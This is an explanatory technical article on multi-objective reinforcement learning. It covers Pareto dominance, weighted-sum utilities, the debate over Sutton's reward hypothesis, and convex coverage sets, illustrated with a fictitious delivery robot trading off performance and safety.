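# Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Convex Coverage Sets: Trading Off Safety, Cost and Performance

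## Rewards with several components, and how policies are compared

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a single numerical reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning deals with tasks where several separate scores measure how well the agent does. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dammed lake. Farmers downstream need the operator to store water through winter and spring for the irrigation season, while people on the shore want the level low enough to avoid floods. Multi-objective methods keep such scores separate and usually return a family of policies instead of one, so that people can compare the trade-offs before choosing. One such family is a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every way of weighting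 the scores.

The mathematics predates most current applications. *Introduction to multiobjectiveMDP*, the guide to a software package for these problems, dates the growth of research interest to the 1980s and cites a survey that found the "multi-objective nature of problems" to be one of the main obstacles to using single-reward models in practice. Mifrani (2023), in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension*, calls a 1982 paper by Douglas J. White seminal but shows that one of its main results is wrong (discussed below).

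### The model with one reward

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step the environment is in some state. For a delivery robot, the state might consist of its position, its battery charge and the locations of nearby people. The agent takes an action, such as turning left or slowing down. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and the action, which is what "Markov" refers to.

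A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same situation, and a stochastic one draws an action at random with set probabilities.

The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and γ is the discount factor, a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and about 3.5 ten steps later. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) notes that researchers typically leave out the discount factor when the process stops after a fixed number of steps.

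Chance affects most runs, so the same policy can earn different returns from one run to the next. A policy's value is its expected return, the average over all the ways a run could go, including the different states in which it could start. With a single reward, this value is one number, so any two policies can be compared, and the best policy is the one with the highest value. With discounting and finitely many states and actions, at least one optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

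### The model with several rewards

A multi-objective Markov decision process, or MOMDP, changes one thing. Each step yields a list of rewards, one for each objective. States, actions and transition probabilities stay as they were. The return becomes a list too, and so does the expected return, which now goes by the name of value vector:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The symbol E stands for the average over runs, and each r is now a list, which one adds component by component.

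MO-Gymnasium's *Deep-Sea-Treasure* is a much-used test problem in which the agent steers a submarine through a small grid until it reaches a treasure. The reward has two components, the value of the treasure at the current position and −1 for every time step. A route that takes n steps to a treasure worth 23.7 therefore has the undiscounted value vector (23.7, −n). By convention, higher is always better, so costs and delays enter as negative numbers. An objective with an ideal level, such as a room temperature, can be scored as minus its distance from the ideal, though a degree too cold may need a different penalty from a degree too warm.

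The same model fits tasks very different from the submarine task. In *MoFlow* (2026), a method for assembling workflows for AI agents, a state is a partly built workflow, an action is one edit to it, and accuracy and cost are objectives that may conflict. In *MO-Playground* (2026), Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot on six objectives at once, including smoothness, efficiency and arm swinging.

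A policy's value vector depends on the starting point and the discount factor, and the choice of discount factor can affect how the objectives compare. *Introduction to multiobjectiveMDP* gives a five-period example with two states. Starting from the first state, one policy is worth about 3.40 on the first objective and 3.14 on the second without discounting, but 1.98 and 1.52 with a discount factor of 0.7. The second objective loses about half its value and the first somewhat less, presumably because more of the second objective's reward comes late.

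### Six policies for a delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot has two objectives, performance and safety, and six deterministic policies. The robot and the numbers are fictitious, and the units are arbitrary.

| Policy | Performance | Safety | Policies that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | none |
| F | 2 | 5 | B and D |
| D | 3 | 6.5 | none |
| B | 5 | 6 | none |
| E | 6 | 3.5 | none |
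| C | 7 | 2 | none |

Policy A, with value vector (1, 8), is very safe but delivers little, while policy C, with (7, 2), delivers a lot but is the least safe of the six. The value vectors alone don't determine which is better, because each policy is ahead on one objective and behind on the other. Value vectors are therefore only partially ordered, and because some pairs have no clear winner, the policies can't all be ranked from worst to best.

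One policy is clearly better than another only when it Pareto-dominates the other, meaning that its value is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. D, with values of 3 and 6.5, dominates F, with values of 2 and 5. B, with values of 5 and 6, also dominates F. Someone who wants more performance and more safety therefore has no reason to choose F.

The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Here it consists of A, D, B, E and C. With F removed from the table, performance rises and safety falls from each row to the next, so any gain on one objective comes with a loss on the other.

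Dominance settles only two of the fifteen pairs among the six policies, and it tends to settle fewer as objectives are added. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) puts the chance that one of two randomly chosen solutions dominates the other at 1/2ᵐ⁻¹ for m objectives. The formula follows from treating each objective as a fair coin toss between the two solutions, since each solution has a 1/2ᵐ chance of winning every toss. With two objectives the chance is one half, and with six, as for the humanoid, it is 1 in 32. These figures are only a rough guide, because real policies are not random draws and real objectives are often correlated, but the direction is plausible. Adding objectives will probably leave a longer list of policies that dominance alone cannot shorten.

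The front also depends on which policies one allows, and White's mistake concerns this choice. His equations work backwards from the last step. For every state, they keep the set of undominated totals still obtainable from there. To get the set for the previous step, they add an action's reward to the probability-weighted average of one kept total for each possible next state, repeat this for every combination of action and kept totals, and discard the dominated results.

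Mifrani tested this on a small model with two states, two actions in each state and three decisions, which makes 64 deterministic policies. Evaluating all 64 from the first state gave six undominated value vectors. White's equations gave thirteen, including (30.0, −7.8), which none of the policies attains.

The problem arises because White's equations can assign different plans to different possible next states. Two runs that reach different next states may later arrive at the same state, and each would then have to continue with its own plan. A policy that depends only on the time and the current state cannot do this, because it has no memory of the earlier states. With a single reward the problem does not arise, because one continuation is best for every run that reaches the state. Mifrani also shows that White's equations give the right front for a larger class of policies, those that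 can also depend on earlier states. A Pareto front is therefore always defined for a particular class of policies, and a claim to have found it means little unless the class is known.

### Utility functions and weighted sums

Dominance removes only F. The value vectors alone are not enough to choose among the remaining five, as *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) points out. We also need a utility function, a rule that turns a value vector into a single number (many papers call it a scalarisation function). It may be an explicit formula or the unstated preferences of the person who picks an option. Either way, it restores a complete order, since any two numbers can be compared.

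The simplest utility function is the weighted sum. Each objective gets a weight, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and the utility of a policy is

w·V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₘVₘ

With equal weights of 0.5 on performance and safety, the first three policies come out as follows:

- A: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 4.5
- B: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.5
- C: 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.5

B scores highest of the six policies at these weights. A and C tie, although they deliver parcels in almost entirely different ways. With weights of 0.2 on performance and 0.8 on safety, A scores 6.6, B 5.8 and C 3.0, and A is the best of the six.

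Weights are rates of exchange between objectives. With a weight of 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on performance, one point of safety is worth four points of performance, so the preference depends on what a point measures. If an engineer rescored safety in units a tenth the size, every safety figure would be ten times larger and the same weights would express a different preference. Market prices can sometimes set the weights, though usually not for safety. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, a mining company digs up several minerals, the value vector lists the expected kilos of each, and the weights are the day's prices, scaled to sum to 1.

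If every weight is positive, a weighted sum scores a policy higher than any policy it dominates, because none of its terms is smaller and at least one is larger. If a weight is zero, the two can tie. Extreme weights produce extreme behaviour. For example, Janwani and colleagues mention energy-efficient policies that keep a robot completely still.

The weighted sum has another property, on which much of the field's machinery rests. One can apply the weights to the value vector at the end or to the reward list at every step, and the total is the same:

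w·V = w·E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] = E[w·r₀ + γ(w·r₁) + γ²(w·r₂) + …]

The line uses only the fact that multiplying by a constant and adding can happen in either order, inside or outside an average. To check this by hand, suppose policy B always earned its (5, 6) in two undiscounted steps, first (2, 1) and then (3, 5). At equal weights the steps score 1.5 and 4, which add up to 5.5, as before.

Fixing the weights turns the MOMDP into an ordinary MDP with one reward per step, which any standard algorithm can solve. Most of these algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state as the expected reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. This equation holds only if rewards add up over time.

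The derivation assumes that all objectives share one discount factor, which is the usual convention but not a universal one. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026), on AI agents that use external tools, gives each objective its own factor. With separate factors, weighting the rewards first and then discounting the result at a single rate would no longer reproduce the weighted total. The weight on objective i would have to shrink from step to step in proportion to that objective's discount.

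Utility functions that are not weighted sums generally lack the property. Roijers and colleagues work through the Tchebycheff function, which scores a vector mainly by its worst weighted shortfall from an optimistic target, with a small extra penalty (in their example, 0.01 times the sum of all the weighted shortfalls, including the worst). If the target is (3, 3), both weights are 0.5, and the rewards are (0, 3) at one step and (3, 0) at the next, the undiscounted total is (3, 3), which meets the target and has a utility of 0. Scored separately, each step falls 3 short on one objective and gets −1.515, so the two scores sum to −3.03. An algorithm that maximised the sum of the step scores would therefore not be maximising the user's utility.

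## What a single reward number hides

A weighted sum combines several rewards into one, which any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise. Some researchers conclude that agents never need more than one reward. The best-known version of this view is Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where a scalar is a single number.

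Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, proposed that intelligence serves to maximise reward. The main reply was *Scalar reward is not enough*, by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021). It quotes an example from the first paper, in which an agent earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To keep collecting, the agent might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and eventually quarry its own pebbles. Silver and his co-authors accept that an agent may have several objectives, but hold that one reward can represent weighted combinations of them.

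### The argument and its premises

Applied to the delivery robot, the argument for a single reward needs three premises:

1. One reward exists whose expected sum captures what people want from the robot.
2. Someone knows the weights before training starts.
3. The utility is additive over time, as a weighted sum is.

If all three hold, the argument is right, and computing a family of policies would waste effort because an ordinary algorithm is enough. Roijers and colleagues consider one number the natural choice for a financial trading agent, since its reward is the money it gains or loses. They add only that in large problems, where a learner has to approximate values, the separate objectives can be easier to estimate than their weighted sum.

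Silver and his co-authors also regard multi-objective learning as a specialised problem, and expect a solution to the general problem to cover it. Vamplew and colleagues argue that the multi-objective problem is the more general one. A single reward is a list of length one, so methods for lists also handle single rewards, while the reverse is not true. This argument settles little by itself, because the two sides disagree about whether every list of rewards can become a single reward without loss, as the reward hypothesis implies.

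### Two policies with the same score

Suppose the robot's designers put a weight of 1/3 on performance and 2/3 on safety. Then:

- A: 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 8 = 5.67
- B: 1/3 × 5 + 2/3 × 6 = 5.67

The other four policies score less. An algorithm that maximises the weighted sum could return either A or B, since both have the same reward, even though performance is 1 in one and 5 in the other. A policy worth (9, 4) or (17, 0) would also score 5.67, so the score alone doesn't guarantee any safety.

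Someone who really holds these weights is indifferent between A and B, so the single reward hides nothing she needs. Hiding the difference matters only if the weights might be slightly wrong. With a weight of 0.32 on performance, A wins by 5.76 to 5.68, but with 0.35, B wins by 5.65 to 5.55. The best score barely changes, while performance jumps from 1 to 5 and safety falls from 8 to 6. Few people could say which of the two weights matches their preferences. An engineer could log performance and safety separately during training, but the log would cover only the policies that training visited, so she might never learn that the other option existed.

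### Which goals fit into one expected sum

The most careful study of the premise that one reward can capture any goal comes from Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They start from a person's preferences between histories, meaning records of everything an agent observed and did, and between gambles in which chance decides which history occurs. They then ask what these preferences must be like for a single reward to reproduce them. Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

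- **Completeness:** of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a gamble that includes X to the same gamble with Y in its place.
- **Continuity:** if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

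Their fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, is new. When the same step is added before each of two histories, the strength of the preference between them may shrink by a factor γ, between 0 and 1. This factor may depend on the added step but not on what follows it.

Their main theorem is that all five conditions hold exactly when a utility u of the following form reproduces the preferences:

u(step, then history h) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(h)

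Here r is a Markovian reward, which depends only on the latest step. The reward hypothesis therefore holds for preferences that meet the five conditions and no others, so the remaining question is whether the preferences we care about meet them.

Completeness is the easiest axiom to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to exclude goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. Somebody still has to choose a policy, since the robot must do something, but a forced choice between two policies doesn't show that they had a rate of exchange between the objectives in mind.

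Independence and continuity fail in constrained problems, which matter for safety. The aim in these problems is to maximise one objective while keeping the expected value of another at or above a limit. Bowling and colleagues demonstrate the failure in a small model with two actions, and the delivery robot is another example. Suppose its operators want as much performance as possible with an expected safety of at least 6. They prefer B, worth (5, 6), to C, worth (7, 2), because only B meets the limit. Suppose they then use mixture policies, which draw one of several fixed policies at random at the start of each run. Both mixtures below draw A with probability 3/4.

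| Mixture | Performance | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| ¾ A and ¼ B | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| ¾ A and ¼ C | 2.5 | 6.5 |

Both mixtures meet the limit, and the one with C performs better, so the operators now favour the mixture with C. No single reward can reproduce this reversal, because the expected sum of a mixture is the average of the expected sums of its parts. If B scores more than C, the mixture with B must score more than the mixture with C.

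Continuity fails because B is better than A and A is better than C, but no mixture of B and C is exactly as good as A. Any chance of C, however small, brings the mixture's safety below 6.

Giving the reward a longer memory helps when only the condition about time fails, but it does not help with safety limits of this kind. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks have no Markovian reward, and gave efficient algorithms that decide whether a task has one and construct it if so. In one of their counterexamples, adapted here to the robot, it may charge at dock 1 in the morning and dock 2 in the evening, or the other way round, but should never use the same dock twice. If one reward made both permitted plans optimal, either dock would be a best choice in the morning and again in the evening, so using the same dock twice would also be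 optimal. Recording the morning's dock in the state solves the problem.

Constrained problems may be goals that a single reward cannot express, or they may not be proper goals at all. Bowling and colleagues lean towards the second view, since such problems do not always fit their formal notion of "goals and purposes". *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, similarly says that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what that phrase means. On the other side, Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) observes that the problems we want to solve are more often than not easiest to specify with several objectives. The distinction matters little to someone who has to write down a safety limit, because in either case no single reward ranks the policies as she does.

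### Why only weighted sums qualify

Suppose a rule ranks all policies by their value vectors. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that one Markovian reward can produce the same ranking, with the environment and discount factor unchanged, only if the rule amounts to ranking by a weighted sum.

The proof represents each policy by its visit counts, which measure how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value under any reward function is then the sum of each count times the reward for that state and action.

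1. Suppose a single reward R gives the right ranking. Policies with the same value vector tie under the rule, so they must also have the same value on R.
2. Take a policy that gives every action some chance. Its counts can shift slightly in any direction that the environment allows, and the result is still the counts of some policy.
3. A shift that leaves every objective unchanged must therefore leave the value on R unchanged. Values are linear in the counts, so the same goes for larger shifts.
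4. A linear quantity that can change only when some objective changes is a weighted sum of the objectives, apart from a possible constant.

The theorem excludes most rules that people might want. Skalse and Abate list four excluded rules: strict priority, where a second objective only breaks ties on the first; ranking policies by their worst objective; counting how many thresholds a policy meets; and maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another. They allow for degenerate exceptions, such as a minimum that every policy meets.

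Suppose an agent with a single state repeatedly chooses between an action that scores 1 on the first objective and an action that scores 1 on the second. The worst-objective rule favours an even split, but no single reward makes that split better than every other policy. If one action has a higher reward, the agent should always take it, and if both have the same reward, all policies tie.

The theorem is about whether a reward can rank all policies correctly, which is a demanding standard. If the designers want only one particular deterministic policy to be optimal, they can always give a reward of 1 when the agent does what that policy would do and 0 otherwise. But they need to know the policy already to write this reward. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter standard by arguing that training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimum, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect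 policies correctly. This seems right for robots, though less pressing for small problems that a computer can solve exactly. Their earlier workshop paper was more bluntly titled *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. The later paper's claim, that Markovian rewards cannot express most multi-objective tasks, is closer to what the proof establishes.

The same paper has two further results on what a single reward can express, even when there is only one objective. Many people would take a certain 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, though the gamble averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no replacement reward has a sum that captures the standard forms of this risk aversion on every conceivable run. They also consider the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does.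 A suitable reward exists for any one known environment, but no single reward works in all environments.

Ordinary reward-maximising algorithms are still useful for such tasks. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) studies a class of goals that includes constrained problems. It too shows that no fixed reward expresses these goals, and it reformulates the problem so that the reward changes during training.

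### Whether agents could work out the objectives themselves

Evolution selects only for reproductive success, yet it produced animals with separate drives such as hunger, thirst and pain. Vamplew and colleagues see this as evidence that natural intelligence uses several rewards. An animal must respond to pain immediately, for instance, but can tolerate hunger for hours or days, and food is worth more to it when it is hungry than when it is full.

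The biological evidence is weaker than it looks, because a single reward can also be larger for food when the animal is hungry, provided that hunger is part of the state. Evolution can even be used to argue for a single reward, since its one outer objective produced several inner ones, and an agent trained on a single reward might develop them as well. Vamplew and colleagues object on practical grounds that the agent would have to modify its own internal structure, and that designers who can list the objectives may as well build them in.

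Vamplew and colleagues begin their safety argument with the pebble collector, which reminds them of a well-known thought experiment about a superintelligent agent that consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They argue that several rewards are usually easier to specify than one that captures everything, and that separate values help after an accident because reviewers can see which trade-off the agent made and what the alternatives were. The point about accidents is more convincing. Separate rewards don't protect against a danger that nobody thought to list, and a pebble collector with two badly chosen rewards would hardly be safer than one with a single bad reward. Vamplew and colleagues also acknowledge that several objectives would not guarantee control over a system of superhuman intelligence.

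### Three situations that call for separate rewards

Even where a single reward could in principle be enough, specifying it before training may be impossible or not worth the effort. Roijers and colleagues distinguish three situations: the weights on the objectives are unknown until use, users cannot state the weights, or the weights are known but the utility is nonlinear.

**Known weights, nonlinear utility.** In this case, the premise that utility is additive over time fails. In the earlier Tchebycheff example, the step scores did not add up to the utility of the total. Rewarding the agent at each step with the change in the utility of its running total makes the rewards add up to the overall change in utility. In that example, the running total goes from (0, 0) to (0, 3) to (3, 3), and its utility rises from −1.53 to −1.515 to 0. The step rewards are therefore 0.015 and 1.515, which sum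 to the full increase of 1.53.

But the second reward depends on what the agent collected before, so the state must include the running totals. With three objectives and ten possible totals on each, every original state becomes a thousand states. The fix also requires the utility to apply to each run's total, not to averages over many runs. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a method designed for separate rewards may be preferable here, even though the user needs only one policy.

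**Weights unknown until use.** Suppose a public transport system has to keep both travel times and pollution low. Economists can put a price on the working time that commuters lose, and the operator pays for pollution by buying credits on a market. Both objectives convert into money, so a weighted sum is the right utility. But the price of credits changes constantly, and computing a new plan every day may not be feasible in a complex system. The operator can instead compute in advance a set that contains a best plan for every possible price, then each day pick the best plan for the current price.

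The set takes more computation than a single plan, so it is worth computing only if prices change often or replanning is slow. The same choice applies to learning agents. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent given only the weighted total has no basis for adapting when the weights change. If it receives the rewards separately, it can learn about other trade-offs as it works. An ordinary agent could also be given the price as an extra input and trained at many prices, but it would then already be learning a family of policies.

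**Weights that users cannot state.** Suppose a new train line would make the same transport system more efficient but obstruct a beautiful view. The designer may have no idea how much weight to give the view, and if a legislature decides, its members will probably disagree. An economist could reply that the view's price is the fall in house prices in the neighbourhoods that lose it.

Roijers and colleagues grant that such an estimate is possible in principle. They object that choosing weights in advance means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing between actual alternatives. Given a set of finished plans, the legislators could see how many minutes the view would add to travel time and vote on that. The delivery robot's operators would compare the performance and safety of each policy and pick one, without first deciding whether the weight on safety should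 be 0.65 or 0.68.

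## What a convex coverage set is

Operators who choose between finished policies need the smallest set that includes every policy they might want. Which policies they might want depends on what we know about their utility function. If we know only that it is a weighted sum, the set needs a best policy for every choice of weights, and any policy that is never best can be left out. Roijers and colleagues recommend deriving the set from assumptions about utility in this way. Many other papers take the Pareto front as the solution from the outset.

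### Undominated sets and coverage sets

Let Π be the set of all policies under consideration and V(π) the value vector of policy π. Let f be a utility function with adjustable weights w, so that f(V(π), w) is the utility of π at those weights. The undominated set U contains every policy that is best for at least one choice of weights:

U = {π in Π : for some w, f(V(π), w) ≥ f(V(π′), w) for every π′ in Π}

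A coverage set C is a subset of U that has a best policy for every choice of weights:

for every w, some π in C has f(V(π), w) ≥ f(V(π′), w) for every π′ in Π

In the first definition every policy needs a weight at which it is best, and in the second every weight needs a policy.

The undominated set is unique because each policy either passes the test or fails it, but there can be more than one coverage set because ties leave a choice of which policies to include. If the delivery robot had a second policy worth (1, 8), the same as A, both would be in U, but a coverage set would need only one of them. Policies with different values can also be redundant. With a weight of 1/3 on performance, a policy worth (3, 7) would score 5.67, exactly as much as A and B, and it would not be best at any other weights. It would therefore be in U, but a coverage set could omit it.

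When f is a weighted sum, the literature calls the undominated set the convex hull:

CH = {π in Π : for some w, w·V(π) ≥ w·V(π′) for every π′ in Π}

A convex coverage set, or CCS, is a subset of CH that meets the matching condition:

for every w, some π in the CCS has w·V(π) ≥ w·V(π′) for every π′ in Π

Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, define it in words as a coverage set for all possible linear utility functions.

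If we know only that more of any objective is never worse, we need a Pareto coverage set instead. This is a subset of the Pareto front such that, for every policy in Π, some member either dominates it or has the same value vector. The smallest such set contains one policy for each distinct value vector on the front. For the robot, this smallest set is {A, D, B, E, C}, while the CCS is {A, B, C}.

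The term "convex hull" has a different meaning in geometry, where it usually refers to the smallest convex shape that contains a set of points. For the robot's six value vectors, this shape is a quadrilateral with corners at A, B, C and F. F is a corner because it lies at the lower left of the group, where both objectives are low. But no non-negative weights make F best, so it isn't in the convex hull as this literature defines it.

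Many authors use "convex hull" and "convex coverage set" interchangeably, and *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the CCS as a set of achievable returns, not policies. Allowing zero weights can also put dominated policies in the convex hull. For example, a policy worth (7, 1) would tie with C if all the weight were on performance, so it would be in the hull even though C dominates it. Roijers and colleagues avoid this by requiring every weight to be positive.

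### Points in a plane and lines over the weights

There are two ways to picture a CCS. In the first, each policy is a point, with performance on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. For any fixed weights, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and higher sums lie on parallel lines further up and to the right. The best policy is the last point the line touches as it moves in that direction. Changing the weights tilts the line, and depending on the tilt, the last point it touches is A, B or C.

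D can never beat both A and B because it lies below the line segment between them. The midpoint of that segment is (3, 7), which has the same performance as D and half a point more safety. The midpoint's score is the average of A's and B's scores, so at least one of them scores at least as high as the midpoint. E can never beat both B and C for the same reason, since their midpoint is (6, 4). The midpoints are used here only for the proof, although mixture policies could attain them on average.

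In the second picture, the horizontal axis is the weight w on performance, and the vertical axis is the weighted sum. The weight on safety is 1 − w, so a policy with performance P and safety S scores

wP + (1 − w)S = S + w(P − S)

This is a straight line from S at w = 0 to P at w = 1. The last column of the table gives the smallest gap between each policy's line and the best score.

| Policy | Score at weight w | Best when | Smallest gap |
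|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 − 7w | w ≤ 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 6 − w | 1/3 ≤ w ≤ 2/3 | 0 |
| C | 2 + 5w | w ≥ 2/3 | 0 |
| D | 6.5 − 3.5w | never | 0.33, at w = 1/3 |
| E | 3.5 + 2.5w | never | 0.17, at w = 2/3 |
| F | 5 − 3w | never | 1.67, at w = 1/3 |

The highest line at each weight forms the upper surface. It follows A's line down from 8 to 5.67, then B's down to 5.33, then C's up to 7. The weights where it bends, 1/3 and 2/3, are the corner weights that linear support uses to search for new policies.

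The upper surface is piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of pieces of straight lines. It is also convex, which means that its height halfway between two weights is never more than the average of its heights at those weights. This is because the policy that is best at the halfway point has a score there equal to the average of its scores at the two weights, and neither of those scores can exceed the best score at that weight.

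With three objectives, the lines become planes over a triangle of possible weights, and each policy in the CCS is best over a region of that triangle. Operations researchers have studied the same structure for over sixty years under the name parametric optimisation. Nemesch, Ruzika and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* that finding the best solution for each choice of non-negative weights is equivalent to finding the undominated corners in the picture with points.

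### Why deterministic policies are enough

A policy could depend on the whole history or choose actions at random, so Π can be infinite. For weighted sums, however, it is enough to search the policies that are both deterministic and stationary, meaning that they depend only on the current state. Roijers and colleagues prove this in a few lines for discounted problems with finitely many states and actions:

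1. Fix any weights w, which turns the MOMDP into an ordinary MDP.
2. Every such MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, and no policy of any other kind scores higher.
3. A CCS of the deterministic stationary policies contains a policy that scores at least as high as that one at w.
4. This holds for every w, so the set is also a CCS of all policies.

Mifrani found that Pareto fronts can change when policies are allowed to remember earlier states, but the upper surface stays the same because memory and randomness cannot raise the best weighted sum. The same proof works for tasks with a fixed number of steps, such as Mifrani's, if the policies can also depend on the time step.

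A finite CCS therefore always exists in these problems, since there are only finitely many deterministic stationary policies. The convex hull can still be infinite if random choices are allowed. Every mixture of A and B then ties for best at w = 1/3 and so belongs to the convex hull, but a CCS doesn't have to include any of them.

*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) gives a geometric version of the result. If every state is a possible starting point, the value vectors of all stationary policies fill a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides, and each of its corners belongs to a deterministic policy. The paper also shows that, except in a negligible fraction of problems, the policies at neighbouring corners choose different actions in only one state. A small change in the weights can therefore change the best policy's action in just one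 state, though that change may have a large effect on safety.

### How the starting state matters

An ordinary MDP has a policy that is best from every starting state, so we can look for it without knowing where runs begin. But in an MOMDP, the probabilities of the starting states can affect which policies belong to a coverage set.

Suppose the robot starts each run at a north or a south depot and never travels between them. At each depot it can take a careful route or a fast one. The fast route becomes the better choice at the north depot when the weight on performance exceeds 1/3, and at the south depot when it exceeds 2/3. If runs can start at either depot, the CCS needs three policies:

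- careful from both depots, for weights up to 1/3
- fast from the north and careful from the south, for weights from 1/3 to 2/3
- fast from both depots, for weights of 2/3 or more

The remaining policy, which is fast only from the south, is never best. But if all runs start at the south depot, it ties for best at every weight of 2/3 or more, because its choice at the north depot no longer matters. It could then be in a CCS, which would need only two policies.

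For weighted sums, which policies are best at each weighting depends on which starting states are possible, not on how likely each one is. Changing the odds between the depots from 50:50 to 90:10 would change the value vectors but not the best policies. At any given weights, some policy is best from both depots, so a policy can have the best average only if it is also best from each.

### Weights as beliefs about a hidden objective

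The upper surface also appears in research on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). In a POMDP, the agent cannot see the full state, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. In 1980, Chelsea White and Kwang Kim showed how to turn an MOMDP into a POMDP.

Suppose only one of the objectives is real and the agent doesn't know which. The state then consists of the ordinary state, which the agent sees, and the identity of the real objective, about which it never receives any information. If the robot believes that performance is the real objective with probability 0.3 and safety with probability 0.7, policy B has an expected score of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.7. This equals B's weighted sum with those probabilities as weights. Like weights, the probabilities in a belief are non-negative and sum to 1, so a POMDP solution that covers every belief also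 covers every choice of weights.

White and Kim proved that the two problems have the same solutions when the number of steps is fixed. MOMDPs could therefore be solved with existing POMDP algorithms, except those that plan only for the agent's current belief, which would be like planning for only one choice of weights.

The translation also makes the problem look harder than it is. No algorithm can solve every infinite-horizon POMDP, but algorithms can compute the CCS of a discounted MOMDP exactly. General POMDP methods also track plans that depend on past observations, although deterministic stationary policies are enough here. For these reasons, Roijers and colleagues consider the translation potentially inefficient, and they note that researchers have developed specialised methods instead.

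### How large the sets get

The size of a CCS is at most the number of deterministic stationary policies, which is 7⁸, or about 5.8 million, with seven actions in each of eight states. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (Yang, 2026) shows that when weights can also be negative, the exact minimum is one policy for each corner of the polytope. The robot would then need four policies, since F is best when both weights are negative. With non-negative weights, it needs only the corners that are uniquely best at some weights, which are A, B and C.

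The size of the smallest CCS can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. In a version of Yang's construction, an agent makes ten choices in a row, and each choice earns one point on one of two objectives used only for that choice. This gives 20 objectives and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of choices. Each combination is the only best one when the weights are spread evenly over the ten objectives where it earns points, so a CCS needs all 1,024 policies.

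Even two objectives can make the set very large. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) describes a family of MDPs whose objectives are the chances of reaching two different targets. With n states, the Pareto curve has at least n^(c log n) corners for some constant c, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. The construction builds on shortest-path problems in which each road has two costs. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan (2018), in *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs*, showed that the same growth occurs even on maps where no roads cross. For shortest paths with two costs, the number of corners is at most n^(log n + O(1)), where O(1) is a bounded term. We can't infer from these worst cases how large the set is in a typical application.

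A Pareto coverage set of deterministic policies can be far larger than a CCS. Yang describes a task in which the agent lands at random in one of m states, each twice as likely as the one before. Suppose the agent then chooses between one point of performance and one point of safety. Every combination of choices gives a different expected performance, because the probabilities are proportional to the place values of a binary number. A policy can gain performance only by losing the same amount of safety, so all 2ᵐ policies are on the Pareto front. With ten states, a Pareto coverage set needs 1,024 policies, while a CCS needs only two, one that always chooses performance and one that always chooses safety. All 1,024 policies score the same when performance and safety have equal weight, so the convex hull contains all of them.

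In experiments with teams of agents that make one joint decision, Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek's *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-objective Coordination* found that algorithms for the CCS scaled to many more agents than existing methods for the Pareto coverage set. *Stochastic Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) drew the average scores of its options at random. The Pareto-optimal set grew from about four or five options with two objectives to over 27 with 100 options and five objectives. This growth fits the earlier estimate for random draws, in which one option dominates the other in fewer pairs as objectives are added.

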